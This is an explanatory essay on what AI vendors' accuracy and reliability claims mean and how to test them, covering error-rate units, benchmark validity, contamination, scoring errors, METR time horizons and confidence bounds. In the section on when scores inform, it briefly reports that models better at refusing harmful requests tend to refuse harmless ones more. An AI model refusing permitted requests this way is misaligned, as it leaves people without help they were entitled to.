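# What task-level reliability claims AI vendors should have to substantiate

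## What a task-level reliability claim says

A task-level reliability claim is an express or implied statement about how often an AI product does a specified job correctly under specified conditions. Vendors, the companies that sell AI products to users, make such claims on web pages, in sales meetings and in contracts. They may claim, for example, that an invoice reader is 98% accurate, that a legal research tool does not invent cases, or that a medical note-taker outperforms a human scribe. The vendor may have trained the underlying AI model itself or may pay a model developer, such as OpenAI or Google, for access to one.

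A vendor knows more than a buyer about how often its product fails. It can run the product on thousands of cases, count the failures and choose which figures to publish. The buyer sees a number or a promise, perhaps with a demonstration, and may discover the errors only after paying, when a supplier complains about a wrong payment or a judge cannot find a cited case. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* describes a litigant's lawyer in the United States who defended relying on the research tool Lexis+ AI by citing its "explicit assurance of citation accuracy", but still had to pay a $3,500 fine. Vendors also lose sales when buyers doubt AI's reliability, even if their own products work well. Nicole Black, in *Fighting Hallucinations*, cites a 2026 industry survey in which 84% of legal professionals reported that reduced trust in the results had affected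 their firm's adoption of AI.

### The basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. Accuracy is the share of all cases that a product gets right. It can be misleading when the product is meant to detect something rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 invoices are fraudulent. A program that approves every invoice is 99% accurate but useless for detecting fraud. Its sensitivity, the share of fraudulent invoices it flags, is 0%, while its specificity, the share of legitimate invoices it doesn't flag, is 100%.

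A product that flags 90 of the frauds and, by mistake, 198 honest invoices would have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. Its accuracy would be 97.9%, lower than that of the program that does nothing. The 198 mistaken flags are false positives and make up more than two thirds of the flags a clerk would have to look into.

*Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) points out that reliability has no standard definition. One engineering definition it cites is the capability to deliver required performance over a defined period under specified operating conditions. Performance has no agreed measure for AI, so the paper uses the share of tasks that a system carries out correctly. Buyers need both reliability, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) ties to consistent performance over time and across repetitions, and robustness,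 its term for success under disturbed conditions.

A product is capable of a job if it can do it at all, and reliable if it does it nearly every time. A good demonstration is evidence of capability. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) make a comparison with aircraft, which people trust because they fly repeatedly, within tolerances and in all sorts of weather, not because one once took off.

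In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks, one of customer-service requests and one of general assistant work, and repeated each task five times. Models often failed on repeat attempts at tasks they could solve. Across models released over the 24 months to mid-2026, accuracy rose considerably but overall reliability rose only slightly. Two benchmarks cover only a small part of real work, as the researchers acknowledge, and they did not test later models such as GPT-6 Astra.

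An average success rate doesn't show whether a product fails on the same tasks each time. One measure of consistency takes the success rate p for each task over repeated runs and computes (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the product always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two products could both average 80% on 100 tasks. Product A always completes the same 80 and never the other 20, so its consistency is 1. Product B has an 80% chance of completing each task on every run, so its consistency is 0.36. A buyer can learn which tasks product A fails and keep those for staff, but would have to check all of product B's work because any task could fail.

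### The parts of a complete claim

A complete claim specifies the task, the range of inputs, the product version and settings, what counts as an error and how serious each kind is, the error rate with its uncertainty, and the amount of human review. At least one vendor, Clio, has published much of this list. It tells lawyers in *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* that performance varies by task, source material, jurisdiction, model version, and how testers measure errors.

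A reliability figure can depend heavily on the inputs used in the test. *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (Gómez and Sánchez, 2026) describes an earlier test of older machine-learning methods on Spanish electricity bills. The best method reached a precision (the share of its answers that were right) of 91.86% on bill layouts from its training data. Its precision fell to 67.20% on new layouts, and a vendor could truthfully have published either figure.

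Accuracy also depends on configuration. Gómez and Sánchez gave two general-purpose models (sold for an open-ended range of tasks) the same kind of bill and varied the instructions. The score differed by more than 19 percentage points between bare instructions and the best set with worked examples. Both models are now old, and newer ones may need less detailed instructions, but Rabanser and colleagues still found large differences between models in how well they handled a reworded request. An accuracy figure therefore applies to one configuration, and a vendor that changes the underlying model or rewrites its instructions needs a new figure.

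A reliability claim should state how severe the errors are, because some do much more harm than others. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) reports that AI agents, which act on other software as well as answer questions, commonly have mostly benign failures and some catastrophic ones. Rabanser and colleagues leave harmful errors out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide them. A careful vendor also shows the uncertainty in its error rate by adding an upper confidence bound, the highest error rate still compatible with the test results at a stated confidence, usually 95%. One error in 100 test cases and 100 in 10,000 give the same percentage, but the larger test estimates the true rate much more precisely.

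The amount of human review affects what a reliability claim means. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable if it works unattended. Invoice Data Extraction, itself a vendor, says a system that gets 95% of fields right can reach 99.9% with a well-designed review process. For that, the reviewers would have to catch 98 of every 100 errors. If a vendor advertises the higher figure, the last 4.9 percentage points come from the buyer's own staff, whom the buyer pays in addition to the vendor.

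### The claims vendors make

The simplest kind of reliability claim is a single number. On its page *AI-powered invoice OCR for accurate data extraction*, Rossum advertises "up to 98% accuracy" on invoices but doesn't specify what is being counted. "Up to" sets only a maximum, so a customer's result of 85% wouldn't contradict the claim. The same page promises "error-free data capture" and describes a screen where staff check the results. Workado also used a single figure, "98 percent", in the claim about its detector of AI-written text that led to a US Federal Trade Commission case.

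OpenAI has published a better-specified number for ChatGPT for Clinicians, its version of the chatbot for medical staff, with details of who judged the responses, how many conversations they had and in what setting. According to a statement quoted by TechTarget, physician advisors tried it in 6,924 conversations in their daily work and rated 99.6% of responses "safe and accurate". If each conversation counted as one response, about 28 responses failed. A hospital would want to know how serious those failures were, such as whether they were clumsy sentences or wrong doses.

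Other vendors promise the absence of a fault, usually hallucination, which is the production of false content, such as a court case that does not exist, as if it were fact. LexisNexis' *Lexis+ AI* advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations". The promise covers only the linked citations, and a link can lead to a real case that does not support the sentence before it. LLRX found that LexisNexis later changed "Hallucination-Free" to "Trustworthy" in the title of a 2024 blog post about the feature. The company renamed the product in February 2026, and LexisNexis' *Lexis+ with Protégé* now describes results as "verified and traceable", which is harder to prove false. LLRX found little sign that Harvey, another legal AI company, had ever promised zero hallucinations, and credits it with being open about its hallucination rate. NexLaw (2026) advertises a "99% hallucination-free environment",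 where the 99% could refer to answers, citations or sentences.

Comparisons with people or rivals need a baseline figure, and vendors often leave it out. DeepScribe's *AI Medical Scribe* describes its notes as "more accurate than human scribes" and 59% more accurate than those of GPT-4, a model from 2023. DeepScribe does not name the measure behind the 59%. It can't be the share of correct content if GPT-4 got more than 63% of a note right, because a 59% improvement would then put DeepScribe above 100%. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports that the model produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than the company's GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal safety test. That could be a fall from 50% to 5.5% or from 0.5% to 0.055%, and a business about to give the model access to its files would treat those two cases very differently.

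OpenAI has claimed that ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* notes that the company built the benchmark and tested its own models on it, though it has released the benchmark and cites outside evaluations in which its models also lead.

A claim of time saved implies an error rate. Sunoh.ai's *Medical Scribe* advertises a saving of "up to two hours a day" on clinical notes, alongside customer reports ranging from "an hour or two" to three or four hours. A doctor has to read and correct each draft note, so every error reduces the saving. Sunoh.ai calls the notes "highly accurate" but gives no error rate.

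Finally, a vendor can imply fitness for a job simply by selling to a profession. OpenAI puts "Clinicians" in its product's name and admits only verified physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians* help page leaves these users responsible for all care decisions and tells them to "independently verify information as appropriate". A product can be fit for clinical work and still need checking, just as a careful doctor checks a colleague's work. How much checking is appropriate depends on how often the product is wrong and in what way.

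### An invented example: the 99% accurate invoice reader

In an invented example, a vendor advertises a product as "99% accurate". The product reads supplier invoices and passes the details to a company's payment system. The buyer receives 10,000 invoices a month and makes one payment for each. The product extracts 20 fields from every invoice, such as the supplier's name, the date and the total, and a field has ten characters on average. The advertisement could mean any of the following.

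| What the 99% counts | Errors in a month | Invoices with every field right |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 20,000 of 2,000,000 | about 1,340, if errors fall at random |
| Fields | 2,000 of 200,000 | about 8,180, if errors fall at random |
| Invoices | 100 of 10,000 | 9,900 |
| Payments | 100 of 10,000 | unknown |

The second row comes from raising 0.99 to the 20th power, which gives 0.82. Stampli, which sells invoice software, has the same calculation in its *Finance Index*. Real errors tend to cluster, because one bad scan can spoil a whole page. If the 2,000 wrong fields were all on the same 100 invoices, 99% of invoices would have no errors; if each were on a different invoice, 80% would. Longer documents are less likely to be fully right. The electricity bills in Gómez and Sánchez's test had between 51 and 75 fields that a model could extract. At 99% accuracy per field, with random errors,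 only about 60% of the 51-field bills and 47% of the 75-field bills would be fully right.

Payments do not clearly belong at the top of this scale. A payment can be correct even if the product misread the supplier's street, so a product can get 99% of payments right and still misread many fields. But the 100 errors that a 99% claim allows are all wrong payments, while 100 faulty invoices might contain nothing worse than misspelt addresses.

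An average over fields also hides which fields fail. Yashwant, Paikray and colleagues (2025), in *Invoice Information Extraction*, tested two extraction tools on 102 invoices. The weaker tool got 63% of fields right overall, but 90% for items such as the invoice number, 60% for tax and net amounts, and 58% for the individual lines of goods and services. The stronger tool got 94% right overall and 91% on those lines. The researchers also checked whether net amount, tax and rounding added up to the gross total, and 7% of the stronger tool's results failed such checks. Checking totals is easy and catches many misread amounts, but it cannot catch a wrong bank account number.

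The vendor of the invented product could replace "99% accurate" with this:

> Version 4.2, at its default settings, reads English-language invoices in digital or scanned PDFs of up to five pages, including invoices from suppliers it hasn't seen before. We count an invoice as wrong if the supplier, invoice number, date, currency, total or bank account differs from the document. In September 2026 we ran the product on 3,400 invoices drawn at random from our customers' traffic. It referred 400 to a clerk. Of the 3,000 it passed with no human check, 18 were wrong (0.6%, with a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.9%). In 2 of the 18, the error was in the total or the bank account.

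The vendor can still print "99%" in large type above the claim, now with a unit, and the buyer can use the claim to plan. If the buyer's invoices resemble those in the test, clerks will see about 1,180 a month and about 8,820 will go straight through. Of those 8,820, about 53 will contain an error, or about 80 at the upper bound, and about six will have a wrong total or bank account. A buyer that also wants to match each line of an invoice against a purchase order would have to ask for another figure, because the claim covers six fields, none of which is a line item.

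## What an aggregate benchmark score tells a buyer

A buyer who can't find an error rate for their particular task can often find a benchmark score. Developers publish scores for new general-purpose models, and vendors that build products on those models can quote the scores. Many are aggregate scores, which average results over many items or tasks into one number. That number may accurately record how the model did on the test and still be a poor guide to how the product will do on the buyer's work. The difference can arise at any stage of the test, from choosing the items to counting the right answers.

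### What the test contains

A test has construct validity if it measures what people use it to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences for construct validity. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query from a plain-English request. About 41% used at least some artificial tasks, such as questions about what the characters in a fictional conversation believe. Only 17% drew any items at random from a defined range of tasks, and at least 27% relied partly on whatever data was easy to get. One of the paper's examples is AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score does not predict how the model would handle larger numbers.

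Benchmark makers also have a reason to avoid ordinary work, because items that every model gets right don't help them tell strong models apart. El Filali and Bedar advise that leading models should start at 0.1% to 10% on a new benchmark, and they consider a benchmark already too easy to be useful if the best model starts at 80%. This suits researchers, but the resulting mix of items has little to do with how often each kind of case comes up in a company's work. The score could therefore understate a product's performance on routine cases.

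Some benchmarks measure something other than what their label suggests. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. A typical BBQ item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell, and a model can miss it through prejudice or careless reading. Developers often report BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for a commercial model, so a company that wants software to screen job applicants may learn more from it about the model's reasoning than about its fairness.

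### What an average hides

Suppose that a company wants to extract data from invoices and finds two models with scores on the same three-part benchmark.

| | Summarising contracts | Answering customer emails | Extracting invoice data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 97% | 75% | 90% |
| Model B | 88% | 89% | 90% | 89% |

Model A has the higher average, but it would get 25 of every 100 invoice items wrong, against 10 for Model B. If the developers publish all three scores, the company can ignore the ones it doesn't need or weight all three by its own workload. If invoices make up 80% of the work and the other two tasks 10% each, Model A scores 79.5% and Model B 89.7%. If the company sees only the average, it will probably choose the wrong model.

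Oh (2026), in *Position*, measured how much usually lies behind a claim that a model is the best, or "state of the art". Oh took ten public leaderboards as they stood at the end of 2025, covering language, speech, images, video, tabular data and forecasting, and compared the top models on each in pairs. The model with the better average then faced three tests:

- Its average lead had to exceed 0.2 times the standard deviation of that lead across tasks.
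- It had to win on more than 60% of the tasks.
- Its lead had to survive the removal of any fifth of the tasks.

Model A would fail the test of size. Its lead over Model B averages 1 point, with a standard deviation of about 14 points, which gives a ratio of 0.07.

The better-scoring model failed at least one test in about 52% of all 1,702 pairs, and in 39% to 75% of pairs depending on the leaderboard. Language models did comparatively well, with failure rates of 39% on MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, and 44% on LiveBench. Even on MMLU, the model with the better average won on no more than 60% of subjects in about a third of pairs. Adding tasks did not lower the failure rate, which was about the same with 7 subjects as with all 57.

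The cut-offs are conventions, and Oh does not treat a failed test as proof that a ranking is wrong, because the two models may have different strengths. That gives a researcher reason to phrase a claim more carefully. But a buyer who needs a model for one job has to know what those strengths are, and the average does not show them.

### Leaked items and selective reporting

Contamination happens when test items, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data. The model can then repeat memorized answers, so its score overstates how well it will do on a buyer's documents, which it has never seen. Bean and colleagues found that 38% of benchmarks reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes contamination more likely. Agents with web access can also find the answers during the test.

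A developer can gain an advantage on a benchmark without copying any of its items. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) discuss the suspicion that developers deliberately choose training examples that resemble the tasks in SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark. They also recount how OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and then used it to advertise its o3 model in December 2024. OpenAI and Epoch AI, the company that made the benchmark, kept the funding secret until the launch, and had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Branford and Kraft don't show that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders couldn't have taken the risk into account because they didn't know about the arrangement.

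Benchmark makers can reduce leakage by keeping questions private. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, has a private set of questions for detecting models that have learned the public ones. Buyers can do the same by testing models on their own files, if the vendor has never had those files.

Developers also choose which results to publish. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said of the company's Llama 4 models that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Each score may have been accurate for the model tested, but a customer who downloaded one model would not get all the reported scores. A milder way to make a model look better is to leave out bad results. Oh cites forecasting research in which choosing datasets selectively could make the great majority of methods look like the best.

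### Errors in the scoring

Scoring errors can make a good product look bad. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited tests of agents that operate websites and desktop software as a person would. These tests commonly use scripts that check a web address, a form field or the final state of the machine. Two AI models examined the actions and screenshots from 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of those runs, including all those on which the AI models disagreed.

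The script's verdict was wrong in 23 of the 150 runs, or 15.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. In 16 of these runs, the agent had done the task but the script marked it as failed. The other seven runs involved impossible tasks, including one that asked for the battery level of a virtual machine with no battery. The error rate was about 22% on WebArena and AssistantBench. On WorkArena, where scripts check the records in a business software system, the reviewers found no wrong verdicts in 24 runs.

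Suppose an agent has an official score of 60 out of 100. If the audit's rates held for its 40 failures, about four would be successes and about two would be impossible tasks. Its true score would be 64 out of 98, or about 65%. This correction can only raise the score because the researchers did not audit any runs that the benchmarks had passed. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study that found the opposite error, in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks in one benchmark.

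A benchmark's answer key can also contain errors. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reports a July 2025 investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse, which suggested that around 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions might be incorrect. The exam's makers have since issued a refined version with 1,000 questions, so a buyer comparing old and new scores should check which version each developer used.

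Caban argues that errors at different stages compound. He divides the testing of an agent into the tasks, the simulated users and the grading, gives each a validity between 0 and 1, and proposes that the validity of the final score can be no higher than the three multiplied together:

V(total) ≤ V(tasks) × V(simulated users) × V(grading)

If the three stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of what the test should measure, at most 42% remains (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). Many benchmarks use a language model to simulate the customer. In one study that Caban cites, changing the simulator changed agents' success rates by up to nine percentage points. Compared with real people, the simulators made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately hard ones.

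Caban presents the formula as a rough bound, not a theorem, and for each of the five benchmark set-ups he examined, he could fill in every term except the one for grading. Three of the four benchmarks in those set-ups grade with a single fixed rule, so there is no second grader to compare it with. The audit by Dong and colleagues provides such a comparison, and its results for WorkArena suggest that a fixed rule can work well. The formula also multiplies the losses as if they were independent, but in an actual score, the errors from a script that rejects good work and a task that an idle agent can pass partly cancel out. Caban gives buyers good reason to ask about every stage of a test, but they can't use his formula to calculate how much to discount a score.

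### Test settings and repeated runs

How a tester puts each question to the model affects the score. In many multiple-choice tests, the tester compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D instead of having it write an answer. El Filali and Bedar warn that this method can overestimate performance by favouring models that suit the format. Desai and colleagues found that a shared answer format predicted similar rankings between tests more strongly than a shared subject did. A buyer whose product will write letters to customers should therefore give more weight to tests with written answers than to multiple-choice tests, even those on the right subject.

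Developers also decide which tools a model may use and how long it may reason before answering. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. A vendor might run the same model without those tools, or with less reasoning to save money.

Many benchmark scores come from a single try at each item, so they can't show the inconsistency that Rabanser and colleagues found. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google built a test to show how much this matters. They wrote 544 text and image prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in families of four close variants. They tested eighteen models.

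On Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, the top five models got 96% to 98% right on single tries. When a model had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the same five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the 92.4% was scored by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. All five reached 100% when one success per family was enough, so they had the ability but failed to use it every time. The least consistent of the 18 models fell by 80 percentage points between this lenient measure and the strict one.

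The researchers kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. The test therefore concentrates on known weak spots, and a buyer shouldn't read the 86% score as the rate at which leading models manage simple office work. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than with text. A company buying software to read scanned invoices has more reason to worry about these errors than one that wants help with emails.

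### High scores and paid work

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a measure of how much remote work AI can automate, comes closer to what a buyer wants to know. It gives agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In results Anthropic released in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

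The model that scored 74.2% on expert exam questions matched the professional on about two projects in five. The two figures are not on the same scale, and some of the work that fell short may still have been useful to someone prepared to finish it. But a business that used the exam score to predict finished work would have expected far too much. The index averages over different kinds of project, so a buyer who needs one kind would want the result for that kind alone. Scores can also go out of date quickly. A buyer who ruled out AI for freelance work because of the index's 2025 figure would have relied on a number about one sixteenth of the current one.

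### Why a time horizon is not a reliability figure

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their ability in hours. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert would need for tasks that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizons of public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. These hours describe how hard a task is, not how long a model can work unsupervised, and a model with a 27-hour horizon is as likely to fail as to succeed on a task that hard. A buyer therefore cannot put the hours straight into a staffing plan.

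To find a horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages their successful times. It runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = k × ln(h / t)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%.

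A model's time horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is higher. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, a 2025 model, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These two points give a k of about 0.81. If the same curve held up to 99%, GPT-5's horizon at that success rate would be about half a minute.

Buyers should not rely on that half-minute figure either. In a January note, METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. Its whole suite then had about 230 tasks. The estimates also depend on the shape of the curve. METR found that reasonable alternatives would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. In the January note, METR also warns that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or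 more before they are worth automating.

At a model's 50% horizon, the chance of success can still vary widely between tasks of the same length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A buyer cannot tell from the horizon alone which tasks fall into which group.

Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks. METR's latest update included tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator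 Naam (2026) estimates that 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI sees in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Those ratios depend on his method of converting other benchmark scores into hours, but METR also expects its tidy, self-contained tasks to be easier than most paid work.

Even comparing two time horizons requires care. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. METR designed the measure to track progress over years, and in its January note it puts more weight on the long-run trend than on any one model's figure.

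### When a score informs

Despite these faults, aggregate scores are quite informative, because a model that is strong in one area tends to be strong in others. Desai and colleagues found that rankings on reasoning benchmarks matched rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as closely as they matched rankings on other reasoning benchmarks. The pattern held for models released before and after October 2024. A buyer whose task appears in no benchmark can therefore learn something from a general score. Summarisation was an exception, and safety results were much less consistent. Rankings often differed between benchmarks meant to measure the same kind of safety, and models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones. An average over safety tests can hide that trade-off.

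Aggregate scores also require little work to produce, and every model takes the same test. Desai and colleagues collected results for all 53 models with about 1,050 hours of processor time. A company that wanted to compare as many models on its own work would need to collect cases, agree on right answers and connect each model to its systems. Oh accepts that averages help to identify good models. In the MMLU results, failures of the three tests were most common among the top ten models and became rarer as the comparison widened to the top sixty, which suggests that an average separates strong models from middling ones much better than it ranks the strongest.

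These findings are all about rankings, but a ranking can carry over to a buyer's task even when the error rates do not. Three models might score 95%, 93% and 90% on a benchmark, and 80%, 70% and 50% on a company's own documents. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is perfect. A company relying on the benchmark would choose the right model but badly underestimate how many staff it needed to check the output. It would also be relying on the wrong error rate if it used the benchmark score to decide whether to buy at all.

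There is little direct evidence on how buyers read benchmark scores, so it is unclear how often they make this mistake. Branford and Kraft describe benchmarks as a marketing lever and argue that the scores mislead the public, but they rely on published cases, not observed purchasing decisions. In its January note, METR complains that people frequently misread time horizons, but it does not distinguish buyers from other readers. Some corporate buyers surely know that a model's exam result is not a product's error rate. A small firm with no technical staff is less likely to know this, and a vendor encourages the confusion by printing the score next to a description of the firm's task.

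A score is most useful early in a purchase, when the buyer has dozens of models to cut to a few. At that stage, a large gap on a recent, broad benchmark run with the same settings for every model is a sound reason to drop the weaker one, but a gap of a point or two is not. In the invented comparison above, averages of 90% and 89% are close enough that the company should shortlist both models. To choose Model B, the company needs the invoice column or a trial on its own invoices.

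## How much testing a reliability figure needs

A company trying a product on its own invoices and a vendor planning to publish an error rate both have to decide how many cases to test. The number depends mainly on how low a rate the vendor wants to claim. A few hundred cases can be enough to support a claim of "under 1%". Testing can't establish that a product never makes errors, however many cases are included.

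### When the test finds no errors

A product that reads 100 invoices without a mistake may still have a true error rate above zero. A product that misreads one invoice in 200 on average would get through 100 in a row without a mistake about 61% of the time. An error-free test makes only high error rates implausible, and the upper confidence bound is the highest error rate that remains plausible after the test.

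If the error rate is p, the chance of getting one case right is 1 − p, and the chance of getting n independent cases right is (1 − p)^n. The 95% bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 100 clean cases the bound is about 3%. The table shows how many clean cases each bound requires and how long a person would need to check the results, at five minutes a case.

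| Claim, at 95% confidence | Cases needed, all correct | Checking time |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 59 | 5 hours |
| Under 1% | 299 | 25 hours |
| Under 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| Under 0.01% | 29,956 | 2,500 hours |
| Under one in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 25,000 hours |

To claim a failure rate one-tenth as high, a vendor needs ten times as many test cases. The confidence level matters much less. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on control software trained by trial and error, calculates that a claim of under 5% failures needs about 45 runs without a failure at 90% confidence and 59 at 95%.

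The 95% means that the method gives a bound at or above the true error rate in at least 95% of repeated tests. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) points out that it is not the probability that this product's rate lies below the bound, and that it does not predict error-free use. A buyer with 10,000 invoices a month could see up to 100 errors a month from a product whose error rate really is "under 1%".

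### When the test finds some errors

Most tests of real products turn up errors, and testers then use the Clopper-Pearson bound, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1934. For k errors in n cases, *Available Guardrails* (2026) gives it as the p that solves:

Probability of k or fewer errors in n cases = 0.05

When k is zero, this is the earlier formula. For other values, the spreadsheet function BETA.INV(0.95, k+1, n−k) gives the answer. Each error found raises the number of cases needed to support a claim.

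| Errors found | Cases needed for "under 1%" | Cases needed for "under 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,290 |
| 5 | 1,049 | about 10,510 |
| 10 | 1,693 | about 16,960 |

The 299-case test is small, but most good products would fail it because it allows no errors. A product with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the claimed maximum, has only a 22% chance of passing. In a test of 1,693 cases that allows ten errors, its chance is about 77%. A product with a true rate of 1% would pass either test only about 5% of the time, so the buyer is equally well protected. The extra cases benefit the vendor by making a good product less likely to fail by chance. As the true rate gets closer to the claimed maximum, the number of cases needed for a fair chance of passing grows rapidly.

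The tester must also fix the number of cases before seeing any results. A vendor whose product has a 1% error rate could repeat the 299-case test on fresh invoices, and would have a better than even chance of at least one error-free result within 14 tests. If it published only that result, the calculation would appear sound. *CORE-RL* suggests adding cases only while early results leave the target within reach, which saves money. But a tester who uses the results to decide when to stop needs a sequential procedure, which sets stricter limits to allow for the repeated looks.

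### Random and independent cases

These bounds hold only if the tester draws cases at random from the work that the claim covers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular items in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the items that could have been in it. Evaluators often confuse the two. Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks, and NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The margin of error is wider for generalized accuracy because it includes the chance variation in which questions got into the test. Buyers need to know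 generalized accuracy because their own invoices weren't in the vendor's test.

This affects how a tester should spend a fixed budget. For an average over M tasks with N runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the variance as:

(variance between tasks + average variance of a single run within a task / N) / M

Adding runs shrinks only the second term in the brackets, while adding tasks shrinks the whole expression. In one of their examples, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on one kind of task, which makes up three quarters of its work, and 80% of the time on another kind, for an average of 35%. Running each of 100 tasks once would estimate that average with a standard error of 4.8 percentage points. Ten runs of each task would reduce the error to 2.9 points, and unlimited runs would still leave 2.6. Using the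 same 1,000 runs on 1,000 different tasks would reduce it to 1.5 points. More runs also can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

Testers also need fresh cases for the final test. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, tells them to adjust instructions and settings on one set of cases and report results from another that they haven't looked at. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the cases for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test. A vendor with 1,000 labelled invoices would then test on 200 to 300, enough to support an error rate of "under 1.5%" with 200 or "under 1%" with 300 if the product got every one right. The guide also recommends several runs per item, a stated margin of error, and a power analysis, which calculates how many items a test needs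 to detect a difference of a given size, but it sets no minimum number of items. It builds on NIST's AI 800-2, published as a draft in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the planned guidelines as voluntary.

Test cases from business data are often not independent. Invoices from one supplier share a layout, so a product that misreads one will probably misread others. Survey statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of cases in each cluster and r is the correlation between results in the same cluster. Suppose a test has 3,000 invoices, 30 from each of 100 suppliers. If r is 0.1, they provide as much information as about 770 independent invoices, and a test with no errors supports an error rate of roughly "under 0.4%" instead of "under 0.1%". If the product always succeeds or always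 fails on a given layout, they provide only as much information as 100 independent invoices, and the bound is 3%. The vendor would learn far more by testing one invoice from each of 3,000 suppliers.

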